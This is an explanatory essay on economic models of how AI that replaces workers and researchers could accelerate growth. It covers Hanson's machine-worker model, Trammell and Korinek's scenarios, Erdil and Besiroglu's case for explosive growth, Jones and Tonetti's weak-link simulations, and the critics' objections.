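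Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can get more of it by spending output on it, as it can with machines. People were also accumulable, as in Kremer's model, until rising output stopped leading to more children, which Davidson dates to about 1880 in the richer countries. He imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job a person can for less money. Firms could then spend output on more robot workers, and the loop that sped up growth before 1880 would start again, with rising output leading to more robots instead of more children.

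The economic case for calling AI a new era is that machine workers would free the economy from dependence on the number of people, as factories freed it from dependence on land. This also answers the objection that most great inventions did not change the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, accept that this record makes any new technology unlikely to speed up growth. But they make an exception for AI that can do most work, because labour is the one major input that an economy cannot increase through investment.

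### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson had worked through this case in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the paper in which world product doubles every 18 months. He started from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

Y, A and L are output, technology and labour as before, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Hanson's one unusual step was to split labour into human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U, so that L = H + U. Ordinary computers make workers more valuable, while each of these machines adds one worker to the workforce.

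Whether anyone builds machine workers depends on the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would keep halving every two years. A buyer has to earn back the interest on the money and also the fall in the computer's value, so each machine must earn

(interest rate + rate at which the price falls) × price

a year. At 5 per cent interest, with the price falling at a rate of 35 per cent, a machine worker that costs 100,000 dollars must earn 40,000 dollars a year. If people will do the same job for less, nobody buys the machine. Until then wages are proportional to output per person, so they rise with the economy while the machine gets cheaper, and at some point the two figures meet. From then on firms keep adding machine workers until the wage equals what a machine must earn.

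The formula for steady growth changes when machines can replace human workers. Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h the growth rate of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall.

Before: growth = (a + 0.25h + 0.02p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

After: growth = (a + 0.27p) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

In the second formula, the 0.25 that applied to the slowly growing human population applies to computers instead. With a at 1 per cent, h at 1.5 per cent and p at 34.7 per cent (a halving every two years), the first formula gives 2.07 per cent divided by 0.48, or growth of 4.3 per cent a year. The second gives 10.4 per cent divided by 0.23, or 45 per cent. Because this rate compounds continuously, output rises by 57 per cent over a year. Dividing by a smaller number captures the stronger effect of reinvestment, since part of any extra output goes into more capital, and now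 also into more workers.

Most of the tenfold jump comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices stopped falling, the same formulas would give growth of 2.9 per cent before machines can replace workers and 4.3 per cent after. If prices halve every two and a half years, the pace that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for computing hardware, growth afterwards is 37 per cent. Growth of 45 per cent therefore requires the whole cost of a machine worker to keep falling as chip prices have. That is plausible for office work but much less so for plumbing, where the machine needs a body of motors and steel.

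Hanson's numbers are conservative in other respects. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 per cent, whereas economists often assume that output would double. When he raised all three exponents by a fifth and lowered the growth rate of technology to keep the starting growth rate the same, the doubling time after the transition fell from 18 months to less than six.

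He also modeled a case where people keep some work permanently, since customers might value being served by a human. If 0.05 of the original 0.25 stays human, world product doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### Wages that rise and then fall

Once machine workers exist in this model, people and machines do the same work for the same pay. The price of a machine halves every two years and, if the interest rate is steady, so does the wage. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months, so total output grows rapidly while output per worker, counting both humans and machines, falls. Malthus described the same process with a growing human population. People who own a constant share of all capital would still grow richer, but wages could fall below what a human needs to live on.

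A sudden switch of all jobs at once is unrealistic, so Hanson built a second version with a continuous range of job types. People have a small advantage over computers in some and a large one in others. Computers take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and the border moves up as they get cheaper. Every job complements all the others, so a computer that takes over the bookkeeping makes the salesman more valuable. The human wage is then proportional to

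output per person × share of job types that people still do

which explains how wages can rise for a long time and then collapse. Suppose computers go from 10 to 15 per cent of job types while output per person rises by 10 per cent. The human share has shrunk from 90 to 85 per cent, and wages are up by about 4 per cent.

Hanson's own example covers a later stage, in which computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters. He assumes that the human advantage is three times as large in the last of these job types as in the first, and that output per person grows 22 per cent a year. The change then takes four years, during which output per person rises by a factor of about 2.2. But the human share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so wages drop by about a quarter. After that, wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices, unless there are jobs in which the human advantage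 has no upper limit. A third version of the model, which separates hardware from software and human labour from education, gives much the same result.

This pattern explains how machines could raise wages for two centuries and still lower them one day, as Hanson predicts. But it also means that we cannot use rising wages to judge whether he is right until the border has moved a long way.

### Letting experience improve technology

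In all these versions, technology improves at a constant rate, however large the economy becomes. Hanson also tried a version in which general technology improves with the total output produced so far, and computer prices fall with the total number of computers ever made. He chose the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar doubling time of 16 years.

The result is extremely sensitive to the human exponent. If machines take over enough work to lower it from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth never settles to a steady rate but keeps accelerating. It is hard to believe that replacing one worker in 25 with machines would have this effect, and Hanson set this version aside in favour of his more conservative ones. But it raises the question of how much any of these forecasts depends on the exact values of a few numbers.

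### Output in proportion to machines

The simplest recent model makes that dependence easy to see. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review which they revised in September 2025, begin with machines that are perfect substitutes for people:

Y = A × K + B × L

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of people, and B is the output of one person. A is the output of one machine, measured by how many machines it could build in a year. As machines accumulate, the output of people becomes negligible by comparison, and total output becomes nearly proportional to K. If each machine produces 0.4 of a machine's worth of output a year and the economy invests a quarter of that output in new machines, machines and output grow by 10 per cent a year, before allowing for wear, even if technology does not improve. If A also rises by 1.5 per cent a year, the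 growth rate increases from 10 per cent to 20 per cent after about 47 years.

Even if people respond to this wealth by saving less, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, because the return on it keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek show this under the usual assumptions about how people trade present against future spending. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a related loop between capital and the data from which AI systems learn. Either one alone gives only limited growth, but together they keep increasing each other indefinitely.

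Machines could start to replace workers without getting cheaper. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has 70 trillion dollars of capital and 165 million workers, or about 424,000 dollars of capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income and labour two-thirds, the average worker earns twice as much as that capital. A machine that could do everything the worker does would therefore be worth buying at up to 850,000 dollars, assuming it lasted as long as other capital. That limit rises as the country grows richer. Trammell and Korinek, who credit Hanson with the underlying point, conclude that if such machines are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying.

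### Does it depend on a knife-edge?

Critics object that output is proportional to capital only in a very special case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns set in and growth settles at a finite rate, while if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. Economists call such a boundary a knife-edge, and real economies rarely sit exactly on one.

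The objection is mathematically correct, but the finite growth rate just below the boundary can be very high. If all the accumulable inputs have a combined exponent of s and technology improves at rate a, growth settles at a / (1 − s). The table assumes a is 1 per cent a year.

| Exponent on accumulable inputs | Lasting growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0.33 (roughly capital's share today) | 1.5% |
| 0.77 (Hanson's figures, with constant computer prices) | 4.3% |
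| 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 1.00 | rises without limit |

Replacing labour moves an economy from the top row towards the bottom ones. Going from 0.95 to 1 makes no dramatic difference within a person's lifetime. The uncertainty between 0.77 and 0.95 matters more, because growth in that range might or might not be fast enough to count as a new era.

Erdil and Besiroglu have another reply, which also requires machines to do the research. Better technology then raises output, which funds more machine researchers. Using an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, they calculate that growth accelerates whenever the exponent on accumulable inputs is above 0.68, meaning that doubling all those inputs raises output by more than about 60 per cent. A wide range of exponents meets this condition, but the Foundation for American Innovation doubts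 that an estimate based on human researchers would hold if the number of researchers exploded, and expects the return on extra research to fall towards zero. If the return fell to a third of Bloom's figure, the threshold would rise to about 0.9.

### Land and energy

Any input that investment cannot increase, such as land, keeps the exponent below 1. Trammell and Korinek follow Hanson in adding land as an input with a fixed share of income. Natural resources currently earn less than 5 per cent of income, which is the source of the 0.95 in the table. Growth then rises once, by more than a factor of ten, and stays at the new rate.

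A fixed share assumes that machines can partly make up for scarce land. If they cannot, limits on land and energy eventually stop growth however many machines there are, and the question is when. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even with no gain in efficiency, they think output could grow at least a hundredfold.

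An economy growing at 30 per cent a year would expand a hundredfold in under 18 years. Limits on land and energy therefore seem unable to prevent a burst of explosive growth, but able to end one within a generation. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the 5 per cent share may have stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use resources better, so it is also less reassuring than it looks. If output grew by 20 per cent a year, those inventions would have to come many times faster to keep the share low.

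### When growth rises once, keeps rising or becomes infinite

Trammell and Korinek sort the possible outcomes by what machines can replace and whether land limits growth. In the table, "keeps rising" means that the growth rate itself increases every year but never becomes infinite. An infinite rate means a singularity like the one in Roodman's formula.

| What machines replace | Growth rate | Wages |
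|---|---|---|
| Workers, imperfectly | keeps rising | rise faster and faster |
| Workers, perfectly | keeps rising | stagnate |
| Workers, imperfectly, with land limited | rises once | may rise or fall |
| Workers, perfectly, with land limited | rises once | fall towards zero |
| Researchers only | anything from no clear change to infinite | depend mainly on production |
| Workers and researchers | infinite in most cases | depend mainly on production |

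Whether machines doing research would make growth infinite depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, which needs separate treatment. If machines replace workers only in production, the growth column is quite robust, but the wage column is not.

The effect on wages depends largely on whether machines replace workers perfectly or imperfectly. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have exactly the same skills as local workers, wages return to their earlier level once investors have supplied everyone with tools. If their skills differ, local workers can specialise, and their total pay rises even though pay falls in some occupations. An enormous population of machine workers with slightly different skills from humans could therefore make human work very well paid.

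Wages fall in Hanson's model because it includes the falling price of machines and an implicit fixed input that a huge workforce crowds, both of which this comparison leaves out. Trammell and Korinek describe how wages can also fall because better robots draw investment away from the tools that people use. If capital earns a third of income in the human part of the economy, wages rise only when technology there improves more than half as fast as the robots do, and nobody can yet measure how fast the robots improve.

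### Can an economy build workers fast enough?

Even if output can buy machine workers, the economy has to save enough to buy them quickly for growth to become explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the saving required in a model without technological progress. They assumed that a human brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and used the price of computer chips to estimate that the hardware to run one machine worker costs about 15,000 dollars. In the model, explosive growth then follows if the economy invests a fifth of its output. Rich Western countries have often invested that share, and East Asian countries have invested a much larger one.

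The result is sensitive to the cost of a machine worker. At 50,000 dollars each, explosive growth would require investing 46 per cent of output. Other estimates of the brain's computing are ten times higher, which raises the hardware cost to 150,000 dollars. Explosive growth is impossible at that price, though falling prices would offset the increase in about eight years. Robot bodies are a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of the calculation but mention that an advanced industrial robot costs around 100,000 dollars. Adding one to every machine worker raises the required investment to over 80 per cent of output. At those prices, the model supports explosive growth from machines that do desk work, but robots would have to become far cheaper before it did so for the rest of the economy.

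Factories and power stations also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investment and its results lower the growth rate only slightly. They add that China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent and briefly reached 15, so the threshold is only twice that peak. But China was copying technology that existed elsewhere, so the comparison makes the threshold look easier to reach than it is. How quickly machines can make more machines affects the speed of a transition more than whether one happens.

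### Work that people want people to do

People might keep doing some work because customers insist on it. Chess fans still pay to watch people play, although computers play better. Trammell and Korinek suggest the same might hold for childcare, sport, religious services and the supervision of AI itself. They note that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, although engines replaced them long ago.

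Work that must remain human slows growth only moderately in Hanson's formula, but his function fixes that work's share of income. If everything else becomes cheap and people want human care along with it, they will spend a growing share of their income on care, and the part of the economy that cannot grow quickly will make up more of the whole. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this. They calculate that if a quarter of the work must remain human and other goods are a poor replacement for it, cheap machine labour raises world product only eightfold. The increase is 32-fold if the human share is 10 per cent and 89-fold if it is 5 per cent.

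An eightfold rise takes eight years at 30 per cent a year, or sixty years at 3.5 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the human share is 5 to 10 per cent and that the other goods are better replacements than assumed here, so they consider it very unlikely that such preferences would prevent explosive growth. Their range for the share is a judgement not based on measurement.

The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the human share would not stay small. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earns about 17 dollars an hour, compared with an average wage of two or three dollars in India, because rich customers are willing to pay for a person. It also argues that output has little value without consumers. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, the economy would end up with the equivalent of China's empty cities. Spending on machines counts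 towards world product while it lasts, so a lack of consumers would not prevent a few years of explosive growth. But it is a reason to doubt that such growth would last for decades, unless the machines' owners find much more to buy or machines become customers themselves, which Erdil and Besiroglu do not rule out.

Tasks that machines cannot do limit growth in the same way. Jones (2026) calls them weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and thinks growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Partial replacement can therefore have only a modest effect on growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI that automates a growing share of office work. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

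### The odds that Davidson and Epoch AI gave

Two reports turned these models into probabilities and set the terms of the later debate. In his main text, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 per cent, multiplying a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it causes explosive growth. That figure is a lower bound. In an appendix he gives his actual estimate, about 30 per cent, for a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which world product per person grows faster than 30 per cent a year. He adds that on another day he might have said 15 or 60.

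In the appendix, Davidson gives a 45 per cent chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job a top human worker could do remotely. If such AI arrives, he gives an 80 per cent chance that it tends to cause explosive growth and a 75 per cent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it, for a combined 60 per cent chance of explosive growth. He still considers a slowdown the most likely single outcome, at 40 per cent, because population growth is falling and ideas are getting harder to find.

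The 45 per cent looks like the most outdated part of Davidson's estimate. Trammell and Korinek report that the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus put human-level AI in 2033. Raising the 45 per cent to 90 per cent would increase the chance of explosive growth to 54 per cent, even with Davidson's economic assumptions unchanged.

Economists at the time were far more sceptical. Davidson cites a 2018 survey by Christensen and colleagues, who asked experts to forecast the range of growth in income per person up to 2100. All of them put the chance of average growth above 6 per cent a year at less than one in ten. But the questionnaire showed them growth only since 1900 and did not mention AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what would happen if machines could replace workers.

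Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth a little differently, as a year in which world product exceeds 130 per cent of its highest previous level, so that recovery from a disaster does not count. They conclude that it is about as likely as not this century if AI that can do most or all work arrives, and that anyone who puts the chance below 20 per cent is being unreasonable. (Their introduction gives the same even odds for the arrival of the AI and the growth together, which is a stronger claim, and one they do not argue for.)

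They consider regulation one of the most serious objections. Governments could restrict the training of AI or bar it from courts and hospitals. They compare this to England's attempt, from the 1780s, to keep its industrial lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers got both out of the country, and by the 1840s Parliament had abandoned the bans. The comparison shows how hard it is to stop a profitable technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about governments that want to slow one down at home, as many now do with nuclear power.

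Erdil and Besiroglu also warn against multiplying the chances of surviving each objection as if the objections were independent. AI that was very good at solving problems would find ways around scarce land, slow construction and awkward regulations, while AI that was less useful than the models assume would be held up by several of them at once. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine 30 per cent a year for any length of time. Its main reason is that the models extrapolate from relationships estimated at growth of 2 or 3 per cent to conditions no economy has experienced. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same reason for not being more confident.

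## Can automated research make growth keep accelerating?

Machines that replace workers in production can raise the growth rate, though in some models only once. Machines that replace researchers could have a stronger effect, because research improves the technology that the whole economy uses, including the machines. More output would pay for more machine researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. Whether this loop keeps accelerating growth or weakens over time depends largely on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

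### Why steady growth has needed more and more researchers

Economists usually start from an equation for the growth of ideas. If A is technology and R is the amount of research, then

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

This is Charles Jones's 1999 equation for new ideas, divided by A. As before, δ is a constant and λ allows for duplicated work. β replaces 1 − φ and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at a fixed rate if β is zero, but achieves a smaller percentage improvement every year if β is above zero.

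Jones set β at 0.5 in the 1999 simulation described earlier. He, Nicholas Bloom and two others later measured it by comparing how much research industries did with how fast their products improved, and found a value of about 3 for the American economy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses that value, with λ at 1. Each doubling of technology then makes further progress eight times as hard, since 2^3 is 8.

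Since 1950, American private businesses have raised their total factor productivity, the output they get from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 1.2 per cent a year. With β at 3, research has to grow by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 per cent a year to keep this up, which means doubling about every 19 years. The population grew much more slowly, so a rising share of workers had to go into research, and that share cannot rise for ever. If research stopped growing today, productivity growth would fall to 0.4 per cent a year in 50 years, according to the equation.

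The difficulty varies widely between fields. Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But chips had gone through about 21 doublings in between, so each doubling raised the research needed for the next by only about 15 per cent, which is a β of about 0.2.

### Closing the loop

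Suppose that machines can do all the research. The economy buys them with a fixed share of its output, so R grows as fast as output and no longer depends on the number of people. Output is

Y = A × K^a

where K stands for machines and everything else that investment can increase. Other inputs, such as land and the work that still needs people, stay fixed.

When technology doubles, output doubles at once. Part of the extra output goes into more machines, which raises output again, until machines have grown as much as output has. Output ends up 4 times as large if a is 0.5, and 16 times as large if a is 0.75.

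Research grows in the same proportion, but the doubling of technology makes ideas eight times as hard to find. If a is 0.5, research increases fourfold, so the growth rate halves. If a is 0.75, research increases sixteenfold and the growth rate doubles. The table tracks both economies from an initial growth rate of 2 per cent a year, assuming that investment always keeps machines in step with output.

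| Technology, as a multiple of the start | Year reached (a = 0.5) | Output growth (a = 0.5) | Year reached (a = 0.75) | Output growth (a = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 4 | 300 | 0.5% | 150 | 8% |
| 8 | 700 | 0.25% | 175 | 16% |

With a = 0.75, the formula gives infinite output in year 200. The threshold is a = 1 − 1/β, or 0.67, close to the 0.68 that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated from the same estimate of β. Above the threshold, growth can still accelerate slowly. In this example it takes a century to go from 2 to 4 per cent, because ideas across the economy get harder to find so fast.

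### Linked fields of research

The loop could run faster in fields like chips, where ideas get harder to find much more slowly. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others. Better software makes machine researchers more capable, for example, and better chips make them cheaper. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind, which creates an economic loop. They call growth explosive when it is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, rather than when it reaches the 30 per cent a year used elsewhere in this literature. Growth becomes explosive in their model when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

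A simplified example, with a made-up figure for software, shows how the loops add up. Suppose that the amount of research that machines can do equals the quality of their software times the quality of their chips. Suppose also that machines do all the software research, and that 1 per cent more research eventually improves software by 0.8 per cent. That lets machines do 0.8 per cent more research, which improves software by another 0.64 per cent, then 0.51 per cent, and so on. The original 1 per cent increase in research grows to 5 per cent in total and levels off there.

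If machines also do 5 per cent of the research on chips, a 1 per cent increase in machine research adds 0.05 per cent to chip research. With a β of 0.2, this improves chips by 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 per cent. Each round of the loop now returns 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 per cent for every 1 per cent that went in, so each round is larger than the one before and growth accelerates indefinitely.

Davidson and his coauthors calibrated a simulation to actual trends in AI progress and got a similar result. With fully automated software research and only 5 per cent automation in the other fields, a singularity arrives within six years. The forecast is conditional because it doesn't predict when software research will be fully automated. A slightly lower return to research may also be enough to stop the acceleration. In the example above, if 1 per cent more research improved software by 0.7 per cent instead of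 0.8, each round would return 0.95 per cent and the gains would shrink over time.

Growth figures might give little warning that the threshold was near, as an example with a single field of research shows. Suppose that the number of human researchers grows 1 per cent a year, that technology grows as fast as research does, and that 1 per cent better technology means 2 per cent more machine research. If machines account for a share f of research, long-run growth in per cent a year is

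g = (1 − f) / (1 − 2f)

Growth is 1 per cent without automation, 2 per cent when f is one-third, 3 per cent when f is 40 per cent, 5.5 per cent at 45 per cent and 25.5 per cent at 49 per cent. At 50 per cent the formula gives infinite growth. When growth has doubled, the economy is already two-thirds of the way to this threshold. Actual growth would lag behind these figures because an economy takes time to approach its long-run rate.

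*Data-Driven Automation* models an economy in which AI systems learn from the data that production generates. With a fixed stock of capital, machines take over tasks quickly at first and then ever more slowly. For example, if the share of tasks done by people halved in ten years, the next halving might take twenty years and the one after that forty. People keep doing the last tasks because computing is too expensive to be worth using there, even though machines could do the work. If the economy can invest in more capital, however, growth becomes infinite by a finite date, even if the tasks are strong complements.

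### Weak links

The main argument against a rapid acceleration rests on those last human tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, following electricity, engines and semiconductors. In their model, output requires many tasks, and machines do more of them over time. Growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Until then, the tasks people still do may hold everything else back.

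How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Above 1, tasks are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and every one of them is essential. Suppose a product needs design and assembly, and σ is 0.5. Then

output = 1 / (1/design + 1/assembly)

With 100 units each of design and assembly, output is 50. If design becomes unlimited, output rises only to 100, because assembly has not improved and is now the weak link. The weak-link idea goes back to Kremer, who named a model after the rubber O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

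Jones and Tonetti give a general formula. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third of output | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of output | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
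| 95% of output | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If σ is 0.5, infinite software makes the economy about 2 per cent richer, the same as software's share of output. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1 per cent.

The second row is their case for all cognitive work, including office work. Workers receive about two-thirds of output, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. In their calculation, infinite productivity in cognitive work raises output by 18 per cent, while the formula gives 19. The version of Jones's essay published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives last summer has a gain of 19 per cent, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor. But that version counts cognitive work as half of all inputs, and the formula then gives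 19 per cent if σ is 0.2.

These figures are too low because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If half of all workers lost their jobs to machines, moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same model with a σ of 0.3 would give a gain of about 48 per cent. That is still a one-time gain, and a small one for a scenario in which office work becomes infinitely productive.

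Jones and Tonetti have good evidence that σ is below 1. Computers are widespread, and a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, the share of income that goes to computers would keep growing. Instead, it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. These are upper limits on σ, because they also count tasks that switch from people to machines.

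Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones (2025), a coauthor of the Aghion paper, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of its tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The table above also applies to research if "output" means research output. With a σ of 0.5, drug research would go only twice as fast even if AI were infinitely good at tasks that make up half its cost. Davidson and his coauthors found that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

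### An estimate for the next decade

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. He estimated that about 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI and that businesses could profitably automate a little under a quarter of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, total factor productivity would rise by 0.66 per cent over the decade, which Jones and Tonetti summarize as less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year.

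The method is sound for small changes, and the two estimates differ mostly because they use different numbers. Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with 2023 AI systems and assumed that they would do only a fixed set of tasks. He also left out any effect of AI on research. His figure therefore estimates the effect of early chatbots on productivity and has no bearing on whether automated research could make growth accelerate.

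### How much of past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how weak links have worked so far. In their model, each task goes to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

To find out how fast tasks had switched from people to machines, they needed a history of automation, which no statistical office keeps. They asked Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list about 150 essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each was in each decade. Across private business, the automated share was 33 per cent in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year,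 a pace that has slowed slightly since 2000.

They then split productivity growth into two parts:

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The −0.1 per cent is the growth that would occur if machines improved no faster than people. The 0.35 is capital's share of income, and the 3.6 per cent is how much faster machines improved each year than people, each at their own tasks. So almost all the growth came from machines. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but businesses had never given them any more tasks, 87 per cent of productivity growth since then would not have happened, because better machines were of limited use while people still did the rest of the work.

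Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic", and when they halve the automation rate, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 and the result largely disappears. With σ at 0.5, the estimated growth lost by freezing automation is 134 per cent of the total, which is hard to interpret. The broad finding that growth requires machines to take on new tasks as well as improve is plausible without the exact figures, but the simulations that follow depend on them.

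### Two simulated futures

Their simulations combine the idea equation and the weak links in one model. Businesses invest in machines and research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, so automation speeds up by itself.

In this model, each doubling of ideas makes new ones eight times as hard to find. If machines continue to improve as they have across private business, each doubling eventually raises output, and so research funding, by a factor of about 7. Because that is less than 8, growth approaches a steady rate instead of becoming infinite. That rate is 19 per cent a year in the March 2026 version, but the economy takes centuries to get near it, and a small reduction in the feedback would cut it to 9 per cent. If every machine improved as fast as computers have, the factor would be about 70, far above the threshold of 8.

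Jones calls these two cases "Continuing the Past" and "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of transistors on chips. The results have changed with each draft. In an early abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output in 2060 is 19 per cent above its old trend if the past continues. The figure is 13 per cent in the March version and 15 per cent in slides that Jones presented in May. The table gives the May figures for the growth of American income per person. The slides mark the points but don't name the years, so the years come from the matching charts in the March draft.

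| Case | Start (2020) | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the Past | 2.0% | – | – | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Moore's Law Everywhere | 4.7% | 7.3% | 13.0% | – | – |

Jones's summary on the slides is "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In the fast case, income per person in 2040 is 3.2 times what the old trend would have given. In the March version, income per person becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

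In the fast case, American income grows 4.7 per cent a year from 2020, but actual growth has not come close to that rate for any sustained period since. This doesn't refute the mechanism, because the dates should count from whenever machines in general begin to improve as fast as computers, and that had not happened by 2020.

Jones and Tonetti also compared three possible futures: machines eventually do every task, never take over about 3 per cent of tasks, or approach full automation without reaching it. If past trends continue, these futures look the same for about 75 years, because the last tasks matter only once nearly all the others are automated. We therefore cannot tell from current growth figures whether some work will always need people.

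In his slides, Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks the change will take decades, as it did with electricity and computers, and points out that more than twenty years have passed since self-driving cars completed a desert race in 2005. In his essay, he adds that weak links could bring AI's dangers sooner than its benefits, because breaking a single link, such as the financial system, can do great damage.

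### What the critics dispute

People who work in AI often find these numbers absurdly low. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, contrasts the early draft's figure of 4 per cent extra output by 2040 with the large effects that AI researchers and executives expect within decades or even years. He attributes most of the difference to how seriously economists take weak links.

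The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, makes a more specific criticism in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). He expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fast case. He objects that Jones extrapolates from the pace at which machines took over tasks during the last century, using data that end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Earlier machines each did one narrow job, so every task needed its own invention, but a system that learns many kinds of work could remove many weak links at once.

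Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. He thinks robots able to do general labour will arrive around then, and that ordinary engineering now holds them back more than software does. He expects some weak links after that, such as energy, but none that depend on human labour.

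He also says that Jones's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, and only a little from the slow pace of automation. The model does not support this for the range of elasticities that studies find. If capital's share of income stays steady, growth in income per person is roughly

rate at which people improve + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Fewer human tasks mean that the same number of people can concentrate on each one that is left, which relieves the bottleneck. The table assumes, as Jones and Tonetti do, that people get better at their tasks by 0.5 per cent a year.

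| Human tasks taken over each year (x) | Years to halve the human tasks | Growth if σ = 0.2 | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 41 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 4% (computers) | 17 | 5.5% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 7 | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 26% | 29% | 41% |

Going from the lowest elasticity to the highest raises growth by about 60 per cent at most, while going from the slowest automation to the fastest raises it about tenfold. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the speed of automation, x. The blogger in effect agrees, because he says that putting his assumptions into Jones's model should reproduce his forecast. For growth to reach 30 per cent, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly twelve times the historical pace.

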